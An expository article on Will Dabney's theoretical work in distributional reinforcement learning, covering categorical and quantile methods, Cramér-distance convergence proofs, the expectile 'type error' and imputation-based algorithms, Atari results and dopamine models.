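# Will Dabney's theoretical work on statistics and samples in distributional reinforcement learning

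## Return distributions and Dabney's part in their study

Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns from rewards how to act. For most of the field's history, its algorithms predicted only the average total reward that would follow each available action. Distributional reinforcement learning predicts the whole probability distribution of that total. Will Dabney, a research scientist at Google DeepMind, helped launch the modern form of the approach in 2017 and then co-wrote two papers on its theory, both with Mark Rowland as first author. In *An Analysis of Categorical Distributional Reinforcement Learning*, Rowland, Bellemare and colleagues (2018) studied the method behind the first successful distributional algorithm. In *Statistics and Samples in Distributional Reinforcement Learning*, Rowland, Dadashi and colleagues (2019) looked for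 a single description that would fit all such algorithms.

### The return and its mean

The standard model of the problem is a Markov decision process. At each step the agent is in some state x and takes an action a. The environment then produces a numerical reward R and a next state X′, with probabilities that depend only on x and a. The agent chooses actions according to its policy, which may involve chance. A discount factor γ, at least 0 and below 1, makes later rewards count for less. With γ = 0.9, a reward ten steps away counts for about 35% of its original value. The return is the sum of the discounted rewards from a given state and action onwards, R₀ + γR₁ + γ²R₂ and so on. Because chance can affect every step, the return is a random quantity.

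Classical algorithms estimate only its mean, which the literature calls the value and writes Q(x, a). They rest on the Bellman equation:

Q(x, a) = E[R] + γ E[Q(X′, A′)]

E stands for an average over random outcomes, and A′ is the action that the policy picks in the next state. The equation relates the value at one state to the values one step later, so the agent can learn before a game is over. The agent takes its current estimate for the next state, discounts it, adds the reward just received, and moves its old estimate towards the result.

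Researchers use this equation to work out the returns of a fixed policy (evaluation) and to find a policy whose mean return is as high as possible (control). Q-learning, a classic control algorithm, does this by assuming that the agent will take the action with the highest estimated value at each next state.

The mean return can describe actual outcomes poorly. Dabney and Kurth-Nelson (2020), in *Dopamine and temporal difference learning*, give the example of a computer-controlled figure that jumps across a gap. It either lands on the far side or falls, so its return distribution has two peaks, and the mean lies between them.

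### The distributional Bellman equation

Bellemare, Dabney and Munos (2017), in *A Distributional Perspective on Reinforcement Learning*, removed the averages from the Bellman equation and worked with the random return itself, Z(x, a):

Z(x, a) =ᴰ R + γ Z(X′, A′)

The raised D means that the two sides have the same probability distribution, though their values may differ on any particular run. The randomness on the right-hand side comes from the reward, the move to the next state and action, and the return from there. The environment and the policy produce all three, so a return distribution does not measure the agent's uncertainty about its own estimates, though readers often assume it does.

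The equation becomes the distributional Bellman operator when used as an update rule, computing a state's return distribution from those of its successors. For example, a state might have one action, a certain reward of 1, a discount factor of γ = 0.5 and two equally likely successors. The return from the first successor is 0 or 4 with equal probability, and the return from the second is always 8. Discounting halves these returns to 0 or 2 for the first successor and 4 for the second. Adding the reward gives 1 or 3 for the first and 5 for the second. Since the successors are equally likely, the state's return is 1 with probability 1/4, 3 with probability 1/4 and 5 with probability 1/2.

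The mean of that distribution is 3.5, although no single run from this state returns 3.5. The ordinary Bellman equation gives the same mean with less work. The successors' means, 2 and 8, average to 5, and adding the reward of 1 to half of that gives 3.5.

When the policy is fixed, repeating the update leads any reasonable starting guess to the true distributions. Bellemare and colleagues proved this using the Wasserstein distance, which measures how far probability mass must move, at minimum, to turn one distribution into another. Applying the update to two sets of estimates shrinks the largest Wasserstein distance between them, over all states and actions, to at most γ times what it was, so the update is called a contraction. It is not a contraction under several other common measures of difference, including the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard training loss for predicted probabilities.

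Control is less stable. The estimated means still converge quickly to the right values, but the distributions around them need not converge. The 2017 paper shows how errors can grow with a small example, without discounting, in which one state leads to a second that offers two actions. The first action gives a reward of 0. The second gives 1 + ε or −1 + ε with equal probability, where ε is a tiny positive number, so it is better on average by ε. If the agent underestimates the second action's returns by 2ε, their estimated mean becomes negative and the agent prefers the first action. The next update then sets the estimated return from the earlier state to exactly 0, when the true return is close to +1 or −1, so an error of 2ε grows to an error of 1.

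### Two ways to store a distribution

A computer cannot carry out these updates exactly, except in very small problems. If every state has two successors, the number of possible returns can double with each update and exceed a million after twenty. Rewards that vary continuously can produce infinitely many possible returns, and no finite list of parameters can represent every probability distribution. The agent also seldom has the transition probabilities that the operator needs, so it must rely on the transitions it observes.

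The categorical method fixes a grid of evenly spaced return values in advance and learns a probability for each. The updated distribution rarely falls on the grid, so a projection step maps it back. This step splits the probability of each off-grid value between the two neighbouring grid points, with more going to the nearer one, and moves the probability of any value beyond the ends of the grid to the nearest end point. In the worked example, suppose the grid is 0, 4 and 8. The value 1 lies a quarter of the way from 0 to 4, so three quarters of its probability go to 0 and the rest to 4. Projecting the values 3 and 5 in the same way gives stored probabilities of 1/4, 5/8 and 1/8. The agent now assigns a probability of 1/8 to a return of 8, which cannot occur from this state.

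C51, which Bellemare and colleagues introduced in 2017, is the deep-learning version and uses a grid of 51 values. *Distributional reinforcement learning with linear function approximation* (2019) lists its core parts: a softmax output, which turns a neural network's raw numbers into probabilities that sum to one; the projection, which the paper calls heuristic; and a training step that reduces the KL divergence between the projected target and the current prediction. C51 achieved the best results of its time on a standard set of Atari 2600 video games, but it still chose actions by their mean return, which made the gain harder to explain.

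In *Distributional Reinforcement Learning with Quantile Regression*, Dabney, Rowland and colleagues (2017) instead gave each of a fixed number of points the same probability and let the algorithm learn where to place them. In this quantile method, each point estimates a quantile, the value below which a given share of returns falls. With K points, the shares are 1/(2K), 3/(2K) and so on up to (2K − 1)/(2K). With four points, the worked example has quantiles 1, 3, 5 and 5, which reproduce the target exactly because every probability in the target happens to be a multiple of one quarter. If the second successor were reached with probability 0.6, no four equally weighted points would match the target.

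Dabney and colleagues placed the points using quantile regression, a technique more common in economics. For a share τ, its loss is τ times the error when an observed return exceeds the estimate, and 1 − τ times the error when the return falls short. At τ = 0.9, the loss for an underestimate is nine times the loss for an overestimate of the same size, so the estimate settles where about a tenth of returns exceed it. The quantile points minimise a Wasserstein distance to the target. Minimising that distance directly on samples generally leads to the wrong answer, whereas quantile regression reaches the right one from samples alone. The method also does not require guessing the range of possible returns in advance.

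QR-DQN implements the quantile method with a neural network. *QUOTA* (2018) describes it as using a store of past experience to learn from and a second copy of the network to supply the targets, both taken from the earlier agent DQN. With a loss smoothed near zero, QR-DQN improved on C51's median Atari score by 33%.

C51 and QR-DQN are deep algorithms, but most of the mathematics in the two theory papers concerns tabular ones. A tabular algorithm keeps separate parameters for each state-action pair, which is feasible only when there are few pairs. A deep algorithm computes the parameters with a neural network, so a training step for one state also changes the predictions for others. A proof about tabular algorithms therefore does not automatically apply to the agents that produced the Atari scores.

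### Dabney's career and share of the credit

Dabney earned bachelor's degrees in computer science and mathematics from the University of Oklahoma in 2007 and a doctorate in computer science from the University of Massachusetts Amherst in 2014. He has been a senior staff research scientist at DeepMind. In December 2025, the web page of David Abel, a DeepMind colleague, listed Abel as a member of "the Agency team led by Will Dabney". *Preventing Learning Stagnation in PPO by Scaling to 1 Million Parallel Environments* (Beukman, Khetarpal and colleagues, March 2026), which covers a different part of reinforcement learning, still listed Dabney's affiliation as Google DeepMind.

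The study of return distributions is much older than C51. Bellemare and colleagues trace it to work from 1973 and call it almost as old as Bellman's equation. They claimed that giving it a central place was new, since earlier researchers in reinforcement learning had used distributions for narrower purposes such as avoiding risk. Marc Bellemare writes on a personal site about pioneering the distributional approach at DeepMind and later at Google Brain. The 2017 paper lists Bellemare and Dabney as equal contributors, so Dabney has an equal claim to its results.

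Dabney was first author of the quantile regression paper, which appeared online in October 2017 and in conference proceedings in 2018. With Georg Ostrovski, David Silver and Rémi Munos, he wrote *Implicit Quantile Networks for Distributional Reinforcement Learning* (2018), in which the network learns the full quantile function instead of a fixed set of points. In 2023 MIT Press published *Distributional Reinforcement Learning*, a textbook by Bellemare, Dabney and Rowland. ML Anthology's page *Dabney, Will* lists 53 publications, including a 2025 paper on optimising return distributions that Rowland also co-wrote.

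Dabney's place is less prominent on the two theory papers. The 2018 paper lists Rowland, Bellemare, Dabney, Munos and Yee Whye Teh, in that order. Rowland was then at the University of Cambridge and did the work during an internship at DeepMind. The 2019 paper lists Rowland, who is also the corresponding author, followed by Robert Dadashi, Saurabh Kumar, Munos, Bellemare and Dabney. In machine learning, the last author is often a senior researcher who guided the project, but nothing on the title page shows whether Dabney had that role. Neither title page lists individual contributions, so it is fair to credit the results to the authors jointly.

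In a 2020 post, Dabney and Zeb Kurth-Nelson explain the field to a general audience. They describe a set of predictors that together map out the distribution of rewards. Some give extra weight to good surprises and become optimistic, while others give extra weight to bad surprises and become pessimistic. The post also reports recordings of dopamine cells in mice, made with a Harvard laboratory, in which different cells seemed tuned to different levels of expected reward. It does not discuss the two theory papers, and no talk or interview in which Dabney discusses them has been found.

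### The questions behind the two papers

C51 was a strong algorithm, but the existing contraction proof did not quite apply to it. The proof covers the exact operator acting on complete distributions, whereas C51 projects onto a grid after every update, learns from one observed transition at a time, and trains on a divergence under which the operator is not a contraction. One response to this gap, quantile regression, changed the algorithm to suit the Wasserstein distance. Rowland and colleagues instead kept the categorical method and looked for mathematics that suited it. In their 2018 paper, they studied how much error the grid introduces and whether the method converges when it learns from samples, in both evaluation and control.

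By 2019 there were two successful families of algorithms, each with its own derivation. Rowland and colleagues shifted attention from distributions to statistics, which are numbers computed from a distribution, such as its mean or a quantile. They asked whether one framework could describe the existing algorithms and help to design new ones. They also asked which statistics an agent can learn exactly through Bellman updates, and how to estimate the others with some guarantee on the error. Exactness was in doubt in the quantile method, for example, because each update keeps only K quantiles of the target distribution, so the next update has to start from a distribution rebuilt from those K numbers.

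## Why the categorical method converges

The 2017 contraction proof shows that each exact update shrinks the Wasserstein distance between estimates, but it leaves out C51's projection onto the grid. In 2018, Rowland and colleagues showed that this projection can undo the shrinking for most versions of the Wasserstein distance, but not for the Cramér distance.

### What the projection does to distances

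For a return y between neighbouring grid values z and z′, the projection assigns a fraction (z′ − y)/(z′ − z) of y's probability to z and the rest to z′.

The counterexample in the 2018 paper uses a grid with only two values, 0 and 1. One distribution puts all its probability on 1/4 and another puts all of it on 3/4. After projection, the first gives 0 with probability 3/4 and 1 with probability 1/4, and the second has these probabilities reversed.

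The 2-Wasserstein distance is the square root of the average squared distance that probability moves, under the plan that minimizes this average. Before projection, all the probability moves 1/2, so the distance is 0.5. After projection, half of the probability moves from 0 to 1, which increases the distance to √(1/2), or about 0.707.

Discounting cannot make up for this in general. Two points a distance d apart between 0 and 1 end up √d apart, so a distance of 0.01 becomes 0.1. The relative expansion grows without limit as the points get closer, while a fixed discount factor shrinks distances by a fixed ratio. The projected update still contracts in the 1-Wasserstein distance, which averages the distance travelled without squaring it.

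The Cramér distance compares cumulative distribution functions, which give the probability of a return at or below each value. It squares the vertical gap between two curves, integrates the result and takes the square root. Before projection, the two curves differ by 1 between 1/4 and 3/4, so the distance is about 0.707. Afterwards, they differ by 1/2 from 0 to 1, so the distance is 0.5. For two points separated by d, projection changes the Cramér distance from √d to d, which is smaller whenever d is below 1.

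Projection also leaves the mean of a distribution unchanged, as long as no probability lies outside the grid. The point at 1/4 becomes a return of 1 with probability 1/4 and 0 otherwise, so the mean is still 1/4, but the variance rises from 0 to 3/16. In general, projecting a point adds variance equal to the product of its distances to its two neighbours on the grid. In the earlier example, where returns of 1, 3 and 5 go onto a grid of 0, 4 and 8, the mean stays at 3.5 while the variance rises from 2.75 to 5.75.

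### The contraction argument

The cumulative curve of a distribution on a grid is a staircase, flat between one grid value and the next. The staircase that approximates another curve with the least squared error has that curve's average height over each interval. Rowland and colleagues proved that the projection produces this staircase. For the point at 1/4, the curve is 0 over the first quarter of the interval and 1 over the rest, so its average height is 3/4, the probability that the projection gives to 0.

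The splitting rule, which began as a heuristic in C51, is therefore an orthogonal projection in Cramér geometry. Projecting two distributions never increases the Cramér distance between them, just as projecting two points perpendicularly onto a plane never moves them further apart.

The Bellman operator has three parts. Adding a reward shifts both curves sideways by the same amount, so the distance between them does not change. Multiplying returns by γ squeezes the curves horizontally, which multiplies the integral of the squared gap by γ and the distance by √γ. Mixing the successors averages their curves, and the distance between two such averages cannot exceed the largest distance between the corresponding curves. Since the projection never increases the distance, a whole update shrinks the largest Cramér distance over all states and actions to at most √γ times its previous value.

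The Banach fixed-point theorem, a standard result about contractions, then implies that exactly one set of grid distributions stays the same under the projected update, and that repeating the update converges to it from any start. The factor √γ is larger than the γ in the Wasserstein proof mostly because the two distances have different units. The squared Cramér distance shrinks by a factor of γ.

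In *A Spectral Revisit of the Distributional Bellman Operator under the Cramér Metric*, Wang, Deng and colleagues (2026) study the structure behind the contraction. They point out that the Bellman update acts linearly on the difference between two cumulative curves, though not on the curves themselves. They use Fourier transforms to represent the update, without changing it, in a form where standard tools for linear operators apply. Their analysis covers the exact operator under a fixed policy, so it helps explain the √γ result but does not improve the guarantee for the grid.

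### How close the answer is to the truth

The fixed point generally differs from the true return distributions. Rowland and colleagues bounded the difference with Pythagoras' theorem, which holds in this geometry. The squared error splits into two parts: the squared distance from the truth to its own projection, and the squared distance from that projection to the fixed point. The first part is at most Δ, the largest gap between neighbouring grid values. The second is at most γ times the whole squared error, because the projected update sends the truth to its projection and leaves the fixed point where it is. Calling the largest squared error over all states and actions E, this gives E ≤ Δ + γE, and so

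E ≤ Δ / (1 − γ)

The bound assumes that all true returns lie within the grid. If they can fall beyond either end of the grid by up to δ, with total probability at most q, then Δ in the bound becomes Δ + 2q²δ. A fine enough grid makes the error as small as desired, provided that it covers the returns.

The bound is too loose to be informative for C51. The Atari agent used 51 values from −10 to 10 and a discount factor of 0.99, so Δ is 0.4 and the bound is 40. The squared Cramér distance between two distributions on that interval is at most 20, which occurs when one has all its probability at −10 and the other has all of it at 10. The bound falls below 20 only with more than 101 grid values, and reducing it to 1 takes 2,001.

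C51's real error may be far smaller than the bound, which covers the worst case. The variance added by projection gives a rough idea of how much smaller. Each projection onto C51's grid adds at most 0.2², or 0.04, and each further step of discounting multiplies earlier additions by 0.99². If no target leaves the grid, the total added variance is therefore at most 0.04/(1 − 0.99²), or about 2. A state whose return is certain could thus appear to have a standard deviation of up to 1.4, a spread that covers several grid values. Its squared Cramér error would also be at most 1.4, far below 40.

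### Learning from single transitions

For an agent that learns from one observed transition at a time, Rowland and colleagues studied a mixture update:

new estimate = (1 − α) × old estimate + α × projected target

The step size α lies between 0 and 1. Because the projection treats each possible return separately, the projected targets from single transitions average to the projection of the exact target. The sampling noise therefore has mean zero at every grid value.

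For a fixed policy, the estimates then converge with probability 1 to the fixed point of the projected operator. The theorem covers tabular algorithms with finitely many states and actions, and requires the starting estimates to lie within the grid. For every state-action pair, the step sizes must add up to infinity while their squares have a finite sum. A step size of 1/n at the nth visit meets this condition if the agent never stops visiting any pair.

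The proof uses stochastic dominance to bound the noisy estimates between two noiseless sequences. One distribution dominates another if it gives at least as high a probability of exceeding each threshold. The upper sequence starts with all probability on the highest grid value, and the lower sequence starts with all of it on the lowest. At each stage, each sequence moves halfway towards its own exact projected update. The Bellman operator and the projection preserve dominance, so the upper sequence only moves down, the lower one only moves up, and both converge to the fixed point.

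The agent's estimates start between the upper and lower sequences. Once they are below one bound in the upper sequence, further updates pull them towards a level below the next bound, and eventually the remaining noise is too small to push them above that next bound. The same argument works in reverse for the lower sequence. So for each successive pair of bounds, there is a finite but random time after which the estimates stay between them. Rowland and colleagues adapted this argument from John Tsitsiklis's 1994 proof for ordinary Q-learning.

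For control, convergence also requires that every target fall within the grid before projection and that there be only one optimal policy. When the targets fall within the grid, the projection preserves their means, so the estimated means change exactly as they would in ordinary Q-learning, which converges to the optimal values. Eventually every error is smaller than half the gap between the values of the best and second-best actions in every state. From then on the agent always identifies the optimal action, so it is in effect evaluating one fixed policy, which the first theorem covers. Rounding each return to the nearest grid value would change the means, and the guarantee would no longer hold.

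Both conditions can fail in practice. Agents like C51 clip each Atari reward to between −1 and 1. With γ = 0.99, a return could therefore in principle reach 100, ten times the top of C51's grid. If two actions are equally good on average but have different return distributions, the agent may switch between them forever, and the predicted distributions would switch too.

*ADDQ* (2025) later applied the same two-step proof, first for the means and then for the distributions, to a variant of double Q-learning, and it still assumes a unique optimal policy. *Convergence Theorems for Entropy-Regularized and Distributional Reinforcement Learning* avoids this assumption by rewarding the agent for varied action choices and gradually reducing that reward to zero. The policy then converges to one particular optimal policy, even if there are others, and the return distributions converge as well.

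### The training step that C51 actually uses

Rowland and colleagues used the mixture update in place of C51's own update, which is a gradient step on the KL divergence between target and prediction. They left open whether C51's update converges.

The two updates can behave very differently. The gradient step acts on the raw scores behind C51's softmax probabilities. It changes each score in proportion to the difference between the target probability and the current one, but a change in score has little effect on a probability close to zero. Suppose there are two grid values, and the prediction gives the second a probability of 0.001 while the target gives it 1. With a step size of 0.1, the mixture update raises the prediction to about 0.101, while a tabular version of the KL step raises it to about 0.0012. The 2018 proof does not apply to the KL step because the new estimate is not an average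 of the old estimate and the target weighted by the step size.

*Distributional Reinforcement Learning with Ensembles* (2020) still listed convergence with the KL loss and function approximation, meaning predictions from a shared model such as a neural network, as unsolved. In *Categorical Distributional Reinforcement Learning with Kullback-Leibler Divergence* (2025), Kastner, Rowland and colleagues proved convergence for a modified algorithm that multiplies the gradient by a preconditioner, a matrix that rescales and recombines the gradient's components before each step. They also worked out the variance of the estimates close to convergence and gave advice on changing the learning rate when the number of grid values changes.

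This is a partial answer. It keeps the loss that practitioners use but changes the step, and C51's unmodified update still appears to have no convergence proof.

A related worry applies to algorithms that add an entropy bonus to the return to keep the agent's action choices varied. Many of them also train with a KL loss because it is easy to compute. Wang, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *Distributional Soft Bellman Operator under the Cramér Geometry*, note that using such a loss does not make the update a contraction, so errors in the targets could grow. They prove that the exact operator, with the bonus included, contracts by a factor of √γ in Cramér distance. This gives the algorithms a well-defined target but does not show that KL training reaches it.

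### How much data the method needs

The 2018 theorems guarantee convergence in the long run but give no rate for learning from samples. In *Near-Minimax-Optimal Distributional Reinforcement Learning with a Generative Model*, Rowland, Wenliang and colleagues (2024), with Dabney as the last of six authors, gave a rate for an agent with a simulator that produces N random next states for every state. They observed that the projected update is linear in the heights of the cumulative curves, so a computer can find the fixed point by solving a system of linear equations instead of repeating the update.

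Keeping the 1-Wasserstein error at or below ε at every state, with high probability, requires the number of samples N to grow as 1/(ε²(1 − γ)³), ignoring logarithmic factors. No algorithm can do better, because even estimating the mean return takes this many samples. A 2023 analysis required (1 − γ)⁴ in the denominator, which means roughly a hundred times as much data at γ = 0.99.

The theorem requires a fine grid, with at least 4/(ε²(1 − γ)²) + 1 values. That is 40,001 values when γ = 0.99 and ε = 1, with returns between 0 and 100. A finer grid increases the computation but not the number of samples needed. In experiments on small problems, the categorical method generally beat a quantile method when the discount factor was high or the grid had many values. The quantile method did particularly well in nearly deterministic environments, which is consistent with the grid adding variance to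 deterministic returns.

Kaya and Hashemi (2026), in *A Sharp Finite-Iteration Theory for Asynchronous Categorical Distributional Temporal-Difference Learning*, analysed the mixture update without a simulator. Their analysis covers updates on one transition at a time, including transitions from a single continuous run, where successive states depend on each other. The number of updates needed for a Cramér error of ε grows as 1/(ρε²(1 − γ)²), where ρ is the share of updates that go to the least visited state. They also proved that no method can improve on this rate by more than logarithmic factors. Single runs need some extra time to reach rarely visited states. Because the step size is constant, the error stops falling at some level, and reducing it further requires a smaller step size.

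Both sets of rates are for tabular methods. *Finite Sample Analysis of Distributional TD Learning with Linear Function Approximation* (2025) covers predictions that are linear in a set of features, and again finds that learning the whole distribution is no harder than learning its mean. This result does not apply to deep networks such as C51's, which are not linear in this sense.

The quantile method needed a different kind of proof. *An Analysis of Quantile Temporal-Difference Learning* (2023) explains that the method's updates do not approximate a contraction and may have several fixed points, even in the tabular case.

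## Why statistics must not be treated as samples

Each distributional update starts from the numbers that the previous update stored, so an algorithm's designer has to be clear about what those numbers represent. The quantile method stores quantiles, but its next update uses them as if they were possible returns. In 2019, Rowland and colleagues showed that treating statistics as possible returns works for quantiles but fails badly for expectiles, a closely related family of statistics.

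### Expectiles and quantiles

Whitney Newey and James Powell introduced expectiles to econometrics in 1987. For a level τ between 0 and 1, the τ-expectile of a random return Z is the number q that minimises

E[w (Z − q)²]

where the weight w is τ if Z is above q and 1 − τ if Z is below it. The quantile loss puts the same weights on the plain distance between Z and q. Because of the squaring, the 1/2-expectile is the mean, whereas the 1/2-quantile is the median. This made expectiles attractive to Rowland and colleagues, since an agent's goal is to maximise its mean return.

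Setting the derivative of the loss to zero gives a balance condition:

τ × (average excess of Z above q) = (1 − τ) × (average shortfall of Z below q)

The 0.9-expectile of a distribution is the value q at which the average shortfall below q is nine times the average excess above it. Both averages include all outcomes, with those on the other side of q counted as zero. The 0.9-quantile is instead the value with nine times as much probability below it as above it.

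An expectile therefore depends on how far the outcomes are from it, while a quantile depends only on how many lie on each side. If a return is 0 or 1 with equal probability, its 0.1-quantile is 0 and its 0.1-expectile is 0.1. If the better outcome rises from 1 to 100, the 0.1-quantile stays at 0 but the 0.1-expectile rises to 10.

### The type error

Rowland and colleagues tried a simple way to adapt the quantile method to expectiles. They kept the K equally weighted points but replaced the quantile loss with the expectile loss, which moves each point to the corresponding expectile of the target distribution. They found that the variance of the learned distributions collapsed.

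For example, if the return from a state is 0 or 1 with equal probability, the balance condition reduces to τ(1 − q) = (1 − τ)q, so q = τ. The expectiles at levels 0.1, 0.5 and 0.9 are therefore 0.1, 0.5 and 0.9. If an earlier state always leads to this one, with zero reward and no discounting, both states have the same return distribution, so the update should give the earlier state the same three expectiles.

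The converted method instead treats 0.1, 0.5 and 0.9 as three equally likely returns. The new 0.1-expectile then has to satisfy

0.1 × [(0.5 − q) + (0.9 − q)] = 0.9 × (q − 0.1)

which gives q ≈ 0.209. By symmetry the new 0.9-expectile is 0.791, and the middle one stays at 0.5. The gap between the outer estimates has shrunk from 0.8 to 0.582. Each further step back from the reward multiplies the gap by 8/11, a cut of about 27%. After ten steps it is about 0.03, and the agent in effect predicts a certain return of 0.5, which never occurs.

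Treating expectiles as samples preserves the mean in this example only because the distribution is symmetric. If the return is 1 with probability 0.1 and 0 otherwise, its expectiles at the same three levels are about 0.012, 0.1 and 0.5. Their average is about 0.204, while the true mean is 0.1. Treating them as samples therefore roughly doubles the estimated mean in one update, which could lead an agent that chooses actions by their mean return to pick the wrong one.

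Rowland and colleagues call treating statistics as samples a "type error", after the programming fault of supplying one kind of data where another is required. The number the update stores is a statistic, since it minimises a loss over a whole distribution, but the next target uses it as an outcome. In a six-state chain with a two-peaked reward at the end and a discount factor of 0.9, the converted method fitted the reward distribution well at the last state, but a few states earlier its estimate had collapsed to a single point. The categorical method instead produced distributions that were too wide, because its projection adds variance.

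The quantile method avoids the collapse because its statistics happen to work as samples. Treating its K quantiles as equally weighted samples produces a distribution with those same quantiles at the same probability levels.

QR-DQN, as researchers usually run it, lacks this protection. It uses a Huber version of the quantile loss, which is quadratic for errors up to a threshold, typically 1, and linear beyond it. Every error in the example above is smaller than 1, so this loss has the same minimiser as the expectile loss, and the estimates would collapse at the same rate.

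### Imputing a distribution first

The remedy is to turn the stored statistics back into a distribution before applying the Bellman update. Rowland and colleagues call a rule for doing this an imputation strategy. It takes a list of statistic values and returns a probability distribution whose statistics have those values.

In the example, the three equally weighted points −0.05, 0.5 and 1.05 have expectiles of exactly 0.1, 0.5 and 0.9. With zero reward and no discounting, the update passes these points to the earlier state unchanged. Their expectiles therefore remain 0.1, 0.5 and 0.9, however many times the step repeats.

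None of the imputed distribution's three points is a possible return, and its variance is about 0.20, while the true variance is 0.25. Many distributions share the same three expectiles, and the imputation strategy returns only one of them. Which one it returns doesn't matter when the update only adds a fixed reward and discounts, because expectiles shift and scale with the points, but it does matter when the update mixes several possible rewards or successors, because the expectiles of a mixture depend on more than the expectiles of its parts.

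This leads to a general recipe for distributional algorithms:

1. Choose a set of statistics to learn, and an imputation strategy for them.
2. Impute a return distribution at each possible next state and action from the statistics stored there.
3. Apply the distributional Bellman operator to the imputed distributions.
4. Measure the chosen statistics of the result and store them.

Both established methods fit the recipe. For the quantile method, the imputation strategy places a point of weight 1/K on each stored quantile. The fit is less obvious for the categorical method, which seems to store probabilities rather than statistics. Rowland and colleagues showed that it can equally be described as learning one average for each pair of neighbouring grid values. The averaged quantity is 1 for returns up to the lower value, 0 for returns at or above the upper value, and falls linearly in between.

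In the earlier example, the returns 1, 3 and 5 had probabilities 1/4, 1/4 and 1/2, and the grid was 0, 4 and 8. The average for the pair 0 and 4 is 1/4, and the average for the pair 4 and 8 is 7/8. Imputation recovers the grid probabilities by subtraction. The value 0 gets 1/4, the value 4 gets 7/8 − 1/4 = 5/8, and the value 8 gets the remaining 1/8. These are the same probabilities that the projection gave.

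### The expectile algorithm

Expectile distributional reinforcement learning, or EDRL, applies the recipe to expectiles. No simple formula turns expectiles into points, so EDRL searches numerically for equally weighted points that satisfy the balance condition at every stored expectile. One version solves the balance equations directly, and another minimises the sum of the squared imbalances. The second version also handles estimates that no distribution could have, such as a 0.9-expectile below the 0.1-expectile, which noise during learning can produce.

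The minimisation is not convex in general, although the 2019 paper describes it as such, so convexity cannot be used to rule out misleading local minima. For example, if the only stored statistic is a 0.9-expectile of 0 and one of two points is fixed at −1, the squared imbalance is 0.0121 when the other point is at −0.1, 0.01 when it is at 0, and 0.0001 when it is at 0.1. For a convex function, the middle value could not exceed the average of the outer two, which is 0.0061. The search may still work well in practice.

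An agent learning from experience sees one transition at a time. For each transition, EDRL imputes points from the expectiles at the observed next state, multiplies them by γ, adds the observed reward, and moves each stored expectile a small step down the gradient of its expectile loss. Because this loss is an average over outcomes, the gradients from single transitions average to the gradient for the full target distribution. The same is true of any statistic that minimises an average loss, including quantiles and the averages used by the categorical method.

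Rowland and colleagues tested EDRL on the N-Chain, a row of N states. The agent always tries to move forward, which succeeds with probability 0.95 and otherwise sends it back to the start. Arriving at the start gives a reward of −1, reaching the far end gives +1 and ends the episode, and the discount factor is 0.99. With 15 states, roughly half of all runs go straight to the end. The rest receive the −1 reward at least once and reach the final reward later, so the return distribution has several peaks.

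They learned 1, 3, 5, 7 or 9 expectiles over 30,000 training steps and compared the results with expectiles computed from 1,000 simulated runs. Without imputation, the learned expectiles collapsed, and their average error grew with both the distance from the goal and the number of expectiles. EDRL's error stayed low throughout. When they measured the Wasserstein distance to the true distribution, adding expectiles always improved EDRL, while the version without imputation did poorly with many expectiles or far from the goal. The pattern held when they drew the final reward from a uniform or Gaussian distribution.

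They also imputed points for the Huber version of the quantile method, and the estimation error again fell sharply. This result is relevant to existing practice because a widely used agent has this version as its standard loss. However, the N-Chain tests are small, and they measure the accuracy of predictions under a fixed policy, not the quality of decisions.

### The Atari results

ER-DQN combines EDRL with QR-DQN's neural network. The network predicts 11 expectiles for each action, at evenly spaced levels from 0.01 to 0.99. The sixth expectile, at level 0.5, is the mean, and the agent chooses the action with the highest estimate of it. QR-DQN has to average its quantile estimates to get a mean.

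Rowland and colleagues trained ER-DQN on 57 Atari games with three random seeds. They compared it with DQN, with QR-DQN using 200 Huber quantiles, and with a version of ER-DQN without imputation that learns 201 expectiles. They reported a substantial improvement in the mean human-normalised score, which rescales each game's score against human play before averaging. They suggested that learning the mean return exactly partly explained the improvement, but did not test this separately.

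The individual scores are more mixed. In the paper's table of maximum test scores, ER-DQN beat QR-DQN in 33 games, lost in 22 and tied in 2. If each of the 55 games without a tie were a coin toss, a split at least this uneven would occur about 18% of the time. ER-DQN scored 91,189 in Phoenix against QR-DQN's 15,475, and 1,107 in Venture against 266.5, and it nearly doubled QR-DQN's scores in Beam Rider and Centipede. Gains this large can substantially raise a mean over 57 games. ER-DQN also clearly lost some games, scoring 5.8 against 22.8 in Tennis and 13,091 against 20,509 in Name This Game.

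The comparison with the version that omits imputation is stronger evidence for the paper's main point. ER-DQN beats that version on 38 games, loses on 16 and ties on 3. Coin tosses would produce a split this uneven less than 1% of the time. The two agents also differ in the number of expectiles, but Rowland and colleagues gave the version without imputation 201 because it did slightly better with 201 than with 11. That version still learned to play most games competently, so a badly distorted return distribution does not prevent good play.

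### Expectiles as a model of dopamine

Dabney and colleagues used expectiles to model the brain in *A distributional code for value in dopamine-based reinforcement learning*, published in Nature in 2020. In their model, each dopamine cell signals the error in one prediction of reward. If a cell multiplies positive errors by α⁺ and negative errors by α⁻, its prediction settles at the expectile with level α⁺/(α⁺ + α⁻). *Asymmetric and adaptive reward coding via normalized reinforcement learning* lists four supporting findings. The cells switched from negative to positive responses at different reward sizes, they weighted positive and negative errors differently, these two properties were correlated across cells, and together they allowed the researchers to decode the distribution of rewards. These findings don't explain where the asymmetry comes from, and the same article proposes that a normalised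 response to reward could produce it. *Distributional reinforcement learning in prefrontal cortex* later reported distributional coding and asymmetric learning rates in the anterior cingulate cortex of monkeys, where 94 of 240 neurons recorded in a learning task responded to prediction errors. It found little evidence in other regions, possibly because fewer neurons there respond to such errors. *Striatal Gradient in Value-Decay Explains Regional Differences in Dopamine Patterns and Reinforcement Learning Computations* models two pathways in the striatum, one learning mainly from positive errors and the other from negative errors, which together carry information about the spread of rewards. One of its two algorithms is a simplified version of an extension of EDRL.

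### The cost of imputation

The main criticism of EDRL is that imputation takes a lot of computation and is hard to imagine in a brain. Tano, Dayan and Pouget (2020) made this criticism of the dopamine model in *A Local Temporal Difference Code for Distributional Reinforcement Learning*. In the standard theory, a dopamine cell needs only the reward and its own predictions for the current and next states. In the expectile model, each cell needs a random draw from the next state's return distribution. To produce it, the brain would have to combine all the cells' predictions and solve an optimisation problem every time it computed an error. Letting each cell use only its own prediction for the next state avoids this, but the predictions then do not always converge to the right distribution.

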